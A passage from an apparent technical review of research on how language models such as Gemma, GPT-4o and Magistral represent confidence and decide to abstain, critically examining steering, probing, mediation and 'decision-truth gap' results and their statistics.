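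With Gemma on MMLU, where most of its ratings were high, the swap experiment gave only a trend that did not reach statistical significance.

Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model from Mistral, is a harder case because it writes out its reasoning before it answers. It also rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain". When the researchers corrupted the question, the reasoning and the answer, then restored the newline state, the model recovered a substantial part of its confidence. Swapping newline states also shifted its ratings, mostly upward. But ablating the newline had no more effect than ablating the next token.

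Probes suggest why, since information about Magistral's rating built up over the course of the reasoning, and the last reasoning token held about as much of it as the newline did. The information used at the final colon could therefore have come from the reasoning instead of the newline. This fits the earlier evidence that a reasoning model's rating depends partly on what it has written, and makes the newline less of a bottleneck in such models.

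All six researchers on the newline work described here are employed by Google DeepMind, whose parent company makes Gemma, and the follow-up studies come from the same lab. The Qwen and Magistral results somewhat ease the concern this raises, but an independent replication would still be valuable. Other groups can repeat the experiments because the weights of all three models are public.

### Judgment and correctness

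Although the effects are partial, results from several methods indicate that Gemma's confidence score depends on an internal state that forms before the prompt asks about confidence. This is more than the experiments on hedging established, and it makes it unlikely that the model generates a rating at the last moment from the wording of the request.

The steering and swap experiments don't show that the state mainly represents whether the answer is right, because neither compared right answers with wrong ones. The results could look the same if Gemma stored a general readiness to endorse an answer at the newline, and that readiness only loosely followed accuracy.

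The error-detection study addresses the question more directly because it measured how well the model's verdicts separated its right answers from its wrong ones (d′). Corrupting the answer lowered d′ from 1.17 to 0.09, and restoring the newline's state at layer 30 raised it to 0.89. That state therefore holds enough information for the model to recover most of its ability to detect errors. But the patch copied the whole state, including anything merely correlated with correctness, and may have included a copy of the answer.

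Kumaran and colleagues also trained a probe on the newline's state to predict Gemma's yes-or-no verdict on its answers. The probe's output had a correlation of 0.60 with stated confidence, 0.46 with correctness and 0.21 with the probability of the answer's words. The correlation with stated confidence was still 0.60 among wrong answers alone, where correctness doesn't vary, so the state reflects Gemma's assessment of an answer and not only whether the answer is correct. But the probe was trained on Gemma's verdicts, which were "yes" for 68% of its wrong answers and 98% of its right ones, so one would expect it to follow Gemma's assessments more closely than correctness.

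The study of stated confidence uses the term "self-evaluation", which may also overstate how much the score depends on the model's own knowledge. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models yes-or-no questions about whether they could solve particular problems. On factual questions, the models' answers mostly reflected a shared sense of which problems are hard, with different thresholds for saying yes. Differences in confidence between models on a question barely predicted which of them would do better on it. Moran and Whiting asked for these judgments before the models answered or as hypotheticals, so they did not test the state at the newline. But Gemma's readiness to rate other people's answers is consistent with their findings. The newline may hold an estimate of how plausible an answer looks, with little specific to Gemma's own knowledge.

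The state may also reflect what the model will do next more than whether its answer is correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* found that, in Gemma, the state varies more with whether the model later abstains than with correctness.

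## Steering confidence to change how often a model abstains

A model can give an answer even when it rates its confidence in that answer at only 30%, so a low rating need not affect what the model does. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence determines which questions a model declines to answer. In the first of four phases, the models answered multiple-choice questions with no way to abstain. In the second, they answered the same questions with an abstain option. The researchers then steered one of the models in the third phase, and in the fourth they told the models how confident they had to be before answering.

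### Confidence measured before abstention was possible

The 1,000 questions come from SimpleQA, a collection of difficult factual questions with short answers. Each has four numbered options: the right answer, a wrong answer similar to it, a less similar one and an unrelated one. The model replies with a single digit, and its confidence is the calibrated probability of that digit.

GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right. The researchers then added a fifth option for abstaining and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right.

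This modest gain in accuracy cost many right answers. Per 100 questions, GPT-4o gave about 34 fewer right answers and 23 fewer wrong ones. Its confidence would have supported a better selection, because it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.746. Suppose the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. Withholding the 56.6% of answers with the lowest confidence would then have raised accuracy on the rest to about 82%. (The main text reports a higher AUROC, 0.90, from the calibration questions. All four models in the study show a similar discrepancy, so the two figures may come from different calculations.)

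### The fitted threshold

To relate abstention to confidence, Kumaran and colleagues fitted a curve of this form:

P(abstain) = σ((T − C) / τ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's confidence when it isn't allowed to abstain. T is the threshold, the confidence at which the model abstains half the time. The "policy temperature" τ sets how gradually abstention falls as confidence rises. For GPT-4o, T is about 77% and τ is about 20 percentage points. The curve gives a 73% chance of abstaining at 57% confidence and a 27% chance at 97% confidence.

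The 77% threshold is uncertain. It matches the published coefficients for the regression that includes every predictor, but the coefficients for the regression on confidence alone give a threshold of 56% (2.746 / 4.871). Both regressions must reproduce the same overall abstention rate, and their slopes are nearly equal, so one of the printed intercepts is probably wrong. Such a threshold also isn't evidence that the network compares its confidence with a stored value, because a logistic curve fitted to any predictor crosses 50% somewhere.

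In a regression predicting abstention, a typical change in confidence had about nine times the effect of a typical change in any other predictor. The other predictors were the question's difficulty, how closely it matched the Wikipedia summaries that a search returned, and ten numbers summarizing its meaning. The researchers measured difficulty as the share of 20 runs, with the options in different orders, in which GPT-4o got the question right.

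GPT-4o therefore doesn't simply abstain on questions that it generally finds hard. But some of the other predictors were poor measures. The search failed for 32% of the questions, which all received a score of 0, and the ten numbers captured only 23% of the variation in the summaries of meaning. No predictor measured how familiar the model was with the names in a question, although this familiarity affects refusals in Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

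Confidence alone also had a pseudo-R² of only 0.106, where 0 is no better than predicting the same abstention rate for every question and 1 is a perfect fit. The true connection could be stronger, because the confidence measured earlier was sometimes for a different answer. When the abstain option was present, GPT-4o's preferred choice among the other options changed on 18% of the questions.

Confidence predicted abstention in the other three models too:

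| Model | Right when it had to answer | Abstained when it could | Fitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 77% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 68% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27% to 31% | 38% |

The published figures for Gemma's abstention rate are inconsistent. DeepSeek and Qwen were about equally accurate, but DeepSeek abstained almost twice as often, so how often a model abstains evidently depends on much more than how much it knows. The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out because it abstained on only 4% of the questions, so the result covers only models that abstain more than rarely.

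Measuring confidence before the model could abstain is a strength of this design because the abstain option could not have affected the probabilities. But the evidence is correlational, and a common cause could explain both the confidence and the abstentions.

### Steering Gemma

To get causal evidence, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B, since GPT-4o's hidden states are not public. They worked at the colon that ends the prompt, where the model produces its digit. They built the steering vector by sorting questions according to a margin:

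margin = probability of the best real option − probability of abstaining

The vector is the difference between Gemma's average hidden states on two groups of 25 questions, one with high margins and one with low margins. Gemma had answered all 50 questions correctly with the abstain option present. Each digit from 1 to 4 was about equally common among the answers in both groups, so the vector should not favor a particular digit.

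On 500 other questions, the researchers added or subtracted the vector at one layer at a time, scaled to at most 6% of the hidden state's length. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions. At the greatest strength, averaged over layers 30 to 40, steering toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. The effect peaked at layer 31 of 62. General disruption of the model would not explain why steering in opposite directions had opposite effects, though a comparison with random directions would be a stronger check.

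The vector clearly controls abstention, but it is harder to tell whether it does so by changing confidence, because the margin already includes the tendency to abstain. In the high-margin group, the best option had an average probability of 0.64 and abstaining had 0.12, a margin of 0.52. In the low-margin group, where Gemma had been close to abstaining, the averages were 0.29 and 0.27, a margin of 0.02. The abstain option therefore accounts for 0.15 of the 0.50 difference between the margins.

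The difference vector must therefore contain some of whatever moves Gemma toward or away from option 5, so adding it could change abstention even if confidence played no part. A vector from prompts that never mention abstention would avoid this problem, and later work has used one. Kumaran and colleagues chose to take the vector from the setting where they would apply it, which is common in steering and makes an effect more likely.

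Using only correct answers partly helps the paper's case, because it means the vector's effect does not come from changing some general marker of success. But it also means the experiment cannot show that Gemma abstains because of an accuracy signal. At most, it could show that abstention depends on confidence, which may be a poor guide to accuracy.

### What happened to accuracy

If steering toward low confidence made Gemma withhold its most doubtful answers, its remaining answers should have been more accurate, but they were only slightly so. At the low-confidence extreme, Gemma answered 33.5% of questions, with 59.2% accuracy on those it answered. At the high-confidence extreme, it answered 93%, with 53.7% accuracy.

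When steered hard toward abstaining, Gemma gave about 20 right and 14 wrong answers per 100 questions. As the steering shifted away from abstaining, this rose to 50 right and 43 wrong. The additional answers were right about 51% of the time, compared with 59% for the answers it gave under the hard steering. Gemma was therefore only slightly more likely to withhold wrong answers than right ones.

This is partly because Gemma's confidence was already a poor guide to which answers were correct. Its calibrated probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.631. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, answering only the third of questions on which it was most confident would have given an accuracy of about 67%. The steered model's accuracy was well below that, at 59.2%, so it chose which questions to answer less well than its confidence allowed.

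A vector that increases a model's preference for abstaining by the same amount on every question would produce a similar pattern. The model would first switch to abstaining on the questions where it preferred answering by the smallest margin, and accuracy would rise to the extent that this margin tracks correctness. The small change in accuracy could therefore come from either lower confidence or a greater willingness to abstain at the same confidence.

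### The mediation analysis

Kumaran and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with a mediation analysis, a statistical method that divides an effect among the intermediate quantities (mediators) through which it might pass. They compared two mediators:

- The confidence mediator is the change in the margin relative to the unsteered run. If the best option gains 0.10 and the abstain option loses 0.05, it is 0.15.
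- The decision-rule mediator is the change in how likely Gemma is to abstain at a given level of confidence. The researchers estimated it by fitting separate curves to the steered and unsteered runs.

One unit of steering toward high confidence lowered the log-odds of abstaining by 0.82. Confidence mediated 0.55 of that drop and the decision rule mediated 0.22. The published shares of the total effect are 67% for confidence and 26% for the decision rule.

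The analysis also found a direct effect of 0.32 that passed through neither mediator, which is far more than the 7% these shares leave unexplained. The direct effect and the two mediated effects add up to 1.09, not 0.82, because effects on log-odds do not add up neatly, as the researchers acknowledge. As fractions of 1.09, confidence would account for about half of the effect, the decision rule for a fifth and the direct path for nearly a third. The 67% is better read as a sign that the confidence path was the largest than as its exact share.

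A more serious problem with calling that path "confidence" is that Gemma always gave the digit with the highest probability, so it abstained exactly when its margin was below zero. In the unsteered runs, the best option had an average probability of 0.37 and the abstain option 0.25, a margin of 0.12. If steering lowered such a margin by 0.20, to −0.08, Gemma would abstain.

This would be true of any vector, because the confidence mediator is very nearly the decision itself, measured on a continuous scale. For example, a vector that only made the digit 5 more likely would lower the margin, and the lower margin would lead to more abstentions. The analysis would then attribute much of the effect to confidence.

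The researchers also report a correlation of −0.89 between changes in the probabilities of the best option and the abstain option. They interpret it as a coordinated shift of confidence from abstaining to answering. But the five probabilities always sum to 1, so raising one tends to lower the others.

A mediator measured separately from the digit probabilities would make a better test. For example, the researchers could have steered Gemma, made it choose among the four real options and then asked it to rate its answer. A lower rating would suggest that the vector had changed more than Gemma's tendency to choose option 5.

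### Telling a model how confident it must be

In the last phase, the researchers changed the instructions instead of the hidden states. They told the model to estimate privately, from 0 to 100, the probability that its answer was right. They instructed it to answer if the estimate was above a threshold and otherwise to choose option 5, which now meant asking an all-knowing model for advice. They varied the threshold from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 and gave each model every question at every threshold.

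GPT-4o abstained more often as the requirement rose and less often on questions where its earlier confidence was high. The researchers summarized the balance between the two as the requirement at which the model is evenly split between answering and abstaining:

even point = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

At 80% confidence, this gives 1.80 × 80 − 97.6, or about 46, so GPT-4o is equally likely to answer or abstain when told to require 46% confidence. A model that followed the instruction exactly and trusted its confidence would keep answering until the requirement reached 80%. GPT-4o's evenly split point is about 73% when its confidence is 95%, and only about 10% when its confidence is 60%. It abstains too readily at every confidence level, and the gap between its confidence and the evenly split point is largest when its confidence is low.

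(The confidence in this formula is the researchers' rescaled probability. GPT-4o's private estimate, if it makes one, could be on a different scale, so the model might follow its own estimate faithfully and still appear too cautious.)

The weight on confidence was 1.49 for Qwen, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma. The published even points at 80% confidence are 67.1 for Qwen, 75.7 for DeepSeek and 53.5 for Gemma. They leave out the regression's term for difficulty, so they describe questions that GPT-4o got wrong in all 20 runs. With average difficulty included, the even points are about 70 for Qwen, 97 for DeepSeek and 62 for Gemma. DeepSeek therefore answers too readily on a typical question, although its published figure would make it nearly ideal. The difficulty term is small for GPT-4o and changes its result by only a few points.

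Gemma's result also depended on the wording of the instructions. With GPT-4o's prompt, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the requirement reached 80%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one with the highest abstention rate at a requirement of 100%. Because they did not select it for any link to confidence, the selection does not explain why Gemma's confidence predicted its abstentions. But Gemma's low abstention rate with GPT-4o's prompt does show that a model may need the right wording before it follows the requirement at all.

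This phase gives good causal evidence that instructions change how often the model abstains, because the researchers set the requirement. But they did not set the model's confidence, so the results could look the same if GPT-4o instead ranked questions by familiarity and abstained on more of them as the requirement rose.

Kumaran and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's confidence before and after it received a threshold. Abstention correlated at −0.69 with the earlier confidence and at 0.63 with the threshold. When confidence was measured under the threshold instructions, the correlation was −0.91, and the threshold itself added little. They conclude that the later probabilities already incorporated the instruction and reflected the decision rather than the belief behind it.

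This is a good reason to prefer the earlier measure, but it also counts against the study's interpretation of its steering experiment. Both the steering vector and the confidence mediator came from probabilities measured with the abstain option present, so both probably reflect the decision to abstain as well as confidence. The evidence from the study's cleanest measure of confidence is only correlational.

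### Stated confidence as a second predictor

In a separate run, the researchers also gave each model the question, the options and its answer from the first phase, and asked it to rate that answer on the ten-class confidence scale. The table compares how well the two confidence measures separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC) and predicted later abstention (pseudo-R², with difficulty and the other controls included).

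| Model | AUROC, answer probability | AUROC, stated confidence | Abstention, answer probability | Abstention, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.746 | 0.546 | 0.153 | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.681 | 0.559 | 0.191 | 0.147 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.703 | 0.604 | 0.121 | 0.125 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.631 | 0.533 | 0.143 | 0.175 |

Stated confidence was much worse than the other measure at identifying errors, but it predicted abstention about as well, and better in Gemma. The two measures correlated at only 0.32 to 0.43. In all four models, a regression using both measures predicted abstention better than one using either alone. This also held under the instructed thresholds, although stated confidence then added very little in DeepSeek.

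Replacing each rating class with the accuracy of the answers in it nearly eliminated the expected calibration error (ECE), which fell from 0.266 to 0.001 for GPT-4o. The corrected ratings still helped to predict abstention, but they were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, so the weak discrimination comes from lost information rather than from the scale of the ratings.

These results make it less likely that abstention depends only on how strongly the model favors one option. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a separate evaluation of the answer also contributes, which would fit a second-order account of confidence. But an evaluation with an AUROC of 0.533 distinguishes Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones barely better than chance. The model could also give higher ratings and abstain less on some questions because it has a greater general readiness to endorse answers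 there, for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

Gemma's hidden states provide some support for this alternative. When no abstain option was available, the state at the colon before the answer predicted whether Gemma would abstain on the same question in the later phase. Stated confidence and answer probability together predicted these abstentions with an AUROC of 0.72. After the researchers accounted for both measures, what remained in the state still predicted them with an AUROC of 0.77. Controlling for the probabilities of all four options, or for difficulty and the other predictors, lowered this only to 0.75.

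A probe for correctness at the same position had an AUROC of 0.59, and the part of its output unrelated to the two confidence measures predicted abstention no better than chance. Because the probe is so weak, this is limited evidence that Gemma does not use further information about accuracy. The state before the answer also contains a large signal that predicts abstention and that neither confidence measure captures. The researchers do not identify this signal.

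### Why the position before the answer matters here

Steering at the colon before the answer changed how often Gemma abstained. In their study of stated confidence, Kumaran and colleagues found that steering the same model at the corresponding colon had no effect on its confidence ratings. The results are compatible because the two colons have different roles.

In the abstention experiment, the token right after the colon determines whether the model answers or abstains. The network computes that token from the colon's state, so anything that changes the choice must act through that position. In the rating experiment, the answer was already in the prompt, so changing the colon's state could not change it, and could affect the rating only if a later token used information from the colon.

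The abstention colon is better compared with the final colon of the rating prompt, where the model produces its rating. Steering at that final colon worked best at layers 30 to 35, and abstention steering worked best at layer 31. Both interventions act about halfway through the network, at the position that produces the response. A strong effect there shows that the vector can change the response, but it doesn't show that the model formed a confidence signal earlier and then used it to guide the response.

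The multiple-choice format may also matter, because Gemma seems to start evaluating candidate answers as soon as they appear in the prompt, and a free-form question has no written candidates to evaluate. In the multiple-choice setup, Gemma's internal state at the colon explained up to 58% of the variance in calibrated answer probability, and much of the information it held about stated confidence was separate from that probability.

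The rating study included an informative test at the newline, away from the position that produced the rating, but the abstention study has no equivalent. One could steer the tokens of the answer options, before the final colon, and see whether Gemma abstained more. Patching those tokens between trials with the same abstain probability but different confidence in the best option would be a stronger test, because it would exclude most of the tendency to abstain that is included in the margin.

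## Whether stated confidence tracks correctness or willingness to commit

In the abstention study, the models' confidence ratings predicted abstention about as well as answer probability did, but barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Dharshan Kumaran, who led that study, followed up on this contrast in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), which argues that a model's confidence rating mainly reflects its willingness to commit to its answer.

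### A rating first and a decision later

The experiment uses three separate prompts. In the first, the model answers a question. In the second, it sees the question and its answer and rates its confidence, using either the ten classes or a number from 0 to 100. In the third, it sees the question and answer again and chooses A, to give the answer to a user, or B, to abstain. The first two prompts don't mention abstention, and the third leaves out the rating.

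In the abstention study, the models chose between answering and abstaining in one step, and sometimes favored a different answer than they had earlier. Here, the rating and the decision are about the same answer.

Kumaran first tested four models without reasoning: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B. The questions came from the four-option version of SimpleQA and from MMLU-Pro, a harder, ten-option version of MMLU. The third prompt warned the models that some questions had no correct answer. Abstention rates ranged from 6% to 83%. Every model abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, but only by 3 to 22 percentage points, so the decisions to abstain or answer were a poor guide to correctness.

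### The decision–truth gap

For each confidence measure, Kumaran calculated

decision–truth gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

The first AUROC is the chance that an answer the model later withholds had lower confidence than one it commits to. A positive gap means the measure predicts whether the model commits to an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is correct.

The average gap for stated confidence was +0.16 over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format. These combinations covered eight models, including four reasoning models. The average gap for answer probability, over 23 combinations, was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Removing the warning from the third prompt cut GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA from 72% to 35%, but the two measures still differed in the same way.

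These are the averages of the published AUROCs for the four models without reasoning, with the warning included:

| Measure | Correctness | Abstention | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, ten classes | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Answer probability | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.02 |

Stated confidence and answer probability predict abstention about equally well, but their gaps differ because answer probability predicts correctness much better. Answer probability's smaller gap therefore doesn't mean that it is less related to the decision to abstain. Some individual results also differ from the averages. Answer probability had gaps of +0.14 for Gemma 3 and +0.10 for GPT-4o on SimpleQA.

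### Why a gap alone proves little

A large gap can arise even if a model's ratings are honest, perfectly calibrated estimates of correctness. Suppose a model rates 100 answers at 80%, of which 80 are right, and another 100 at 60%, of which 60 are right. It commits to the first group and withholds the second. Its ratings then predict its decisions with an AUROC of 1, but they predict correctness with an AUROC of 0.62, because many of the answers rated 60% are right and some of those rated 80% are wrong. The gap is 0.38, more than twice the average that Kumaran found.

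This happens because the decision depends only on the rating, while correctness also depends on information the model doesn't have. Kumaran recognizes the problem and describes two accounts, either of which would produce a gap. In the first, the rating is a noisy reading of the evidence that the answer is right, and the model abstains when the rating is low. In the second, the rating also contains a component unrelated to correctness that affects whether the model commits to an answer.

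### The residual test

To tell the accounts apart, Kumaran used answer probability as a stand-in for the evidence and removed its effect from the ratings. This involves fitting a straight line that predicts a model's rating from its answer probability, then keeping only the residual, which is the actual rating minus the predicted one. If the line predicts a rating of 70 for an answer and the model gives it 90, the residual is +20.

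The test also works in the other direction, by removing stated confidence from answer probability. These are the median AUROCs over the eight combinations of model and question set, using the ten-class ratings:

| Residual | Correctness | Abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, with answer probability removed | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Answer probability, with stated confidence removed | 0.69 | 0.63 |

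The ratings therefore help to predict the decision, but not correctness, when answer probability is already known. Answer probability helps to predict both, even when the ratings are known.

In several cases, the rating residual had an AUROC for correctness below 0.5, meaning that wrong answers tended to have higher residuals. The paper treats this reversal as further evidence against the first account, but the method can produce it artificially. If a model gives many answers the same rating, the line still predicts higher ratings for the more probable ones, so the residual ranks those answers in reverse order of probability. The clearest example is Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, where almost 99% of its numerical ratings were 100. Those ratings contain almost no information, yet their residual had an AUROC of 0.215 for correctness. Answer probability had an AUROC of 0.80, so reversing its ranking would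 give a similar value, 0.20.

Ties among the ratings could also hide some of their information about correctness, so the median of 0.49 may be too low. But the ratings also added little in regressions that used all the measures together, which don't have this problem. Answer probability alone accounted for 42% to 87% of what the regressions could explain about correctness, and each type of rating typically added about 2%. The largest contributions from ratings were 11% and 13%, for Qwen and Gemma 3 on MMLU-Pro.

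### What the residual could be

A more basic problem is that both accounts can imply the same test result. Kumaran predicts that on the first account the residual would be pure noise and would predict neither correctness nor abstention. But on that account, the model abstains when its noisy rating falls below a threshold, so the noise affects the decision. The residual would then predict abstention but not correctness, as it would on the second account. The test can rule out only noise that affects the rating but not the decision.

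That is still informative because the rating and the decision came from separate prompts. Something other than answer probability must influence both, and it has little to do with whether the answer is right. It could be a readiness to commit, as the paper proposes, or an error in the model's estimate of correctness.

Suppose a model gives two answers a probability of 0.6 each. When shown them again, it wrongly estimates that one is 90% likely to be right and the other 30%, for reasons unrelated to the truth. It reports those numbers, commits to the first answer and withholds the second. Its ratings then predict its decisions but not correctness, even though they are its actual estimates of correctness. Kumaran partly accepts this point, noting that a subjective estimate can count as confidence without being accurate. The paper therefore describes stated confidence as a "behaviour-facing"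 kind of confidence rather than denying that it is confidence.

The second and third prompts both show the model its earlier answer and ask for a judgment about it, whereas answer probability comes from the prompt in which the model first chose the answer. Ratings and decisions might agree partly because both depend on how the model reassesses its answer, and the same misjudgment could affect both.

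### Answer probability as a stand-in for evidence

The residual test also depends on how well answer probability represents the evidence for an answer. Answer probability was the best available measure, but it was far from complete, with an AUROC for correctness between 0.62 and 0.80. Any evidence it misses may remain in the rating residual.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, tested this role in two-option questions. They used the difference between the model's raw scores for the options, which determines the answer probability. In one task, the model had to say which of two patches had the higher contrast, and the researchers controlled the size of the contrast difference.

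If the score difference reflects the evidence behind the choice, it should predict correctness even among equally difficult images. As the images get easier, it should also grow when the model is right and shrink when the model is wrong. It should shrink on errors because noise seldom outweighs strong evidence, and when it does, usually by only a small margin.

Both patterns appeared in nearly all the tests with simple images, and also when models judged from memory which of two cities had more people. The results were less clear when models had to compare numbers of objects in blurred scenes or check whether an object was present. The score difference still predicted correctness even after accounting for the amount of blur, but it didn't shrink for errors. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether the score difference represents evidence in the same way in such tasks.

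These results support using answer probability as a stand-in when models make simple two-way choices. It may work less well in the residual test, where questions had four or ten options and models had to answer the MMLU-Pro questions without the reasoning those questions often require.

### The hidden state after the answer

Kumaran next examined Gemma 4 31B's hidden state just after the answer. This position is equivalent to the newline that Kumaran and colleagues had linked to Gemma 3's ratings. The prompt contained the question, the options and the model's answer, and did not mention abstention. One probe predicted from this state whether the answer was right, and another predicted whether the model would later abstain.

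The abstention probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 at layer 38, while the correctness probe levelled off at about 0.66. This comparison has the same weakness as the decision–truth gap. The hidden state can contain everything that determines the model's decision, but correctness can depend on facts the model hasn't learned, which the hidden state can't contain.

Together, answer probability and stated confidence in both formats predicted abstention with an AUROC of about 0.82, well below the abstention probe's 0.94. They predicted correctness about as well as the correctness probe did. The state after the answer therefore contains information about whether the model will abstain that the ratings and answer probability don't fully capture.

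Gemma 3 gave similar results, with AUROCs of 0.95 for abstention and 0.64 for correctness. The paper must overstate its abstention probe's advantage over the combined confidence measures, which it puts at nearly 0.30. It gives the combined measures an AUROC of 0.65, although the ten-class ratings alone reached 0.79 on the same questions.

The two probes in Gemma 4 used nearly perpendicular directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.01. On these questions, Gemma 4 abstained after 14.1% of its right answers and 16.9% of its wrong ones, so its decisions had almost no connection with correctness. A probe that predicts abstention would therefore not be expected to resemble one that predicts correctness. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular by default.

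The trials formed two clusters along the abstention direction. The smaller contained 15.7% of them, close to the model's abstention rate of 15.3%. Kumaran concludes that the state is close to a yes-or-no signal about committing, and not just a graded level of confidence. But the clusters may be less distinct than they look, because two bell curves as far apart as the paper reports would give an AUROC of about 0.98, higher than the probe achieved on trials it hadn't been fitted to.

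The paper also says that the signal forms largely after the model has answered, because a probe at the end of the question predicted abstention with an AUROC of only 0.68. But the answer options come after the question, so some of the signal could form while the model reads them, which is when Gemma 3 seems to start evaluating them.

### Steering with the part specific to stated confidence

Kumaran also steered Gemma 4 to test for a causal effect, starting with two difference vectors from the model's state after the answer. One compared the 100 trials with the highest stated confidence to the 100 with the lowest, and the other did the same for answer probability. Unlike the vector in the earlier steering experiment, neither came from a prompt that mentioned abstention.

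In layers 31 to 40, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.35 to 0.48. To isolate what was specific to stated confidence, Kumaran removed the overlap:

v⊥ = v − (v·u)u

Here v is the stated-confidence vector and u is the answer-probability vector scaled to length 1. Subtracting v's component along u leaves v⊥, which is perpendicular to u. This removes only 12% to 23% of v's squared length.

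Kumaran added v⊥, or its opposite, to the hidden state at the last token of the third prompt, where the model chooses between committing and abstaining. The added vector was 12% as long as the hidden state. On 200 test questions, steering toward low confidence made the model abstain more often. Steering toward high confidence had a smaller effect in the opposite direction, perhaps because Gemma 4 abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering. Adding the part of the answer-probability vector perpendicular to v also changed how often the model abstained.

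The decision therefore responds to a direction related to stated confidence even after the part shared with answer probability is removed. The remaining direction may still carry evidence about the truth, because answer probability captures only some of that evidence. It may also reflect something other than readiness to commit, because v was computed from trials sorted by the model's reported confidence and so contains whatever usually accompanies high ratings.

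The small effect of steering toward high confidence also weakens the evidence that the direction itself matters. Most of the overall steering effect is an increase in abstention, which a general disturbance to the model might also cause, and the paper doesn't report a comparison with random vectors. Kumaran also chose the smallest steering strength that reliably changed behavior.

The perpendicular steering has been done only in this model. In Gemma 3, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.80 at the layer where abstention was easiest to predict, so Kumaran judged that too little would remain after the subtraction to interpret clearly.

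Kumaran claims that the confidence report and the later decision reflect the same internal state, and that a direction taken from this state can change the decision. The paper doesn't argue that the report causes the decision, which it could hardly do in this experiment because the rating isn't in the model's input when it decides. This account resembles the common-cause structure more than one in which an accuracy signal drives the report, except that the common cause here is only weakly related to accuracy.

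### Reasoning models

The gap also appeared in four reasoning models: Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3 235B in its reasoning mode, Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-oss-120B. Kumaran tested them on SimpleQA, MMLU-Pro, hard graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions that the models answered in their own words. The gap was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, with a median of +0.16. The exception was Kimi on Humanity's Last Exam, where nearly all its ratings were at the top of the scale.

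Confidence ratings can be informative about correctness even when they predict abstention much better. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-oss-120B's ratings predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.77, higher than any of the models without reasoning, and predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.96.

The residual test is less useful for these models because controlling for answer probability can't remove the effect of evidence that the probability doesn't reflect. A reasoning model has usually settled on its answer before giving it, so the answer's probability reflects little of any earlier doubt. Kumaran tried to reduce this problem by measuring the probability near the end of the reasoning or just after it. Even so, stated confidence predicted correctness better than answer probability did in four of the seven combinations where both were available.

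After Kumaran controlled for answer probability and correctness, the confidence ratings kept a median of 87% of their power to predict abstention. But correctness doesn't measure how strong the model estimated the evidence for an answer to be. A doubtful answer that happens to be right could still get a low rating and lead to abstention.

The agreement between ratings and decisions might come from the written reasoning rather than from a hidden readiness to commit. Both the rating prompt and the decision prompt included this reasoning, so a model that had written down several doubts could read them both times, give a low rating and then abstain.

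### Commitment when mistakes have a cost

Changing the penalty for a mistake is one way to distinguish willingness to commit from belief. A higher penalty should make a model less willing to commit to an answer, but it shouldn't change how likely the answer is to be right. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied this penalty for models including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2.

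A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points and abstaining scored 0. If c is the chance of being right, answering is worthwhile when

c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident. With a penalty of 100, it needs 99%.

The models' confidence ratings stayed nearly the same as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, as they would if they estimated correctness. But the models also kept answering almost every question, so the higher penalties may not have changed their willingness to commit. We therefore can't tell from this result which of the two the ratings track.

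A model's decisions can depart far from what its confidence ratings imply. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's average confidence was 67%, and its decisions matched the best choice given its own ratings only 26% of the time. Using an external rule to pick the best choice from those ratings would have cut its penalty-adjusted losses by more than 80%. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

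These findings are compatible with Kumaran's, because an AUROC measures which answers a model is more likely to withhold, not whether it withholds enough. A model could withhold its lowest-rated answers first and still abstain far too rarely. The instructions may also matter. In the abstention study, GPT-4o abstained more when the prompt stated the confidence it needed, while Wang and colleagues gave models a penalty from which they had to work out the required confidence.

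Ratings may also be a poor guide to commitment in other situations. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that models often bet in the opposite direction to their stated confidence. When challenged by a user, they sometimes defended answers they had rated low and abandoned answers they had rated high. This would be unexpected if ratings expressed a general readiness to stand by an answer, so the readiness that Kumaran identified may be specific to the choice of whether to answer.

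## Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

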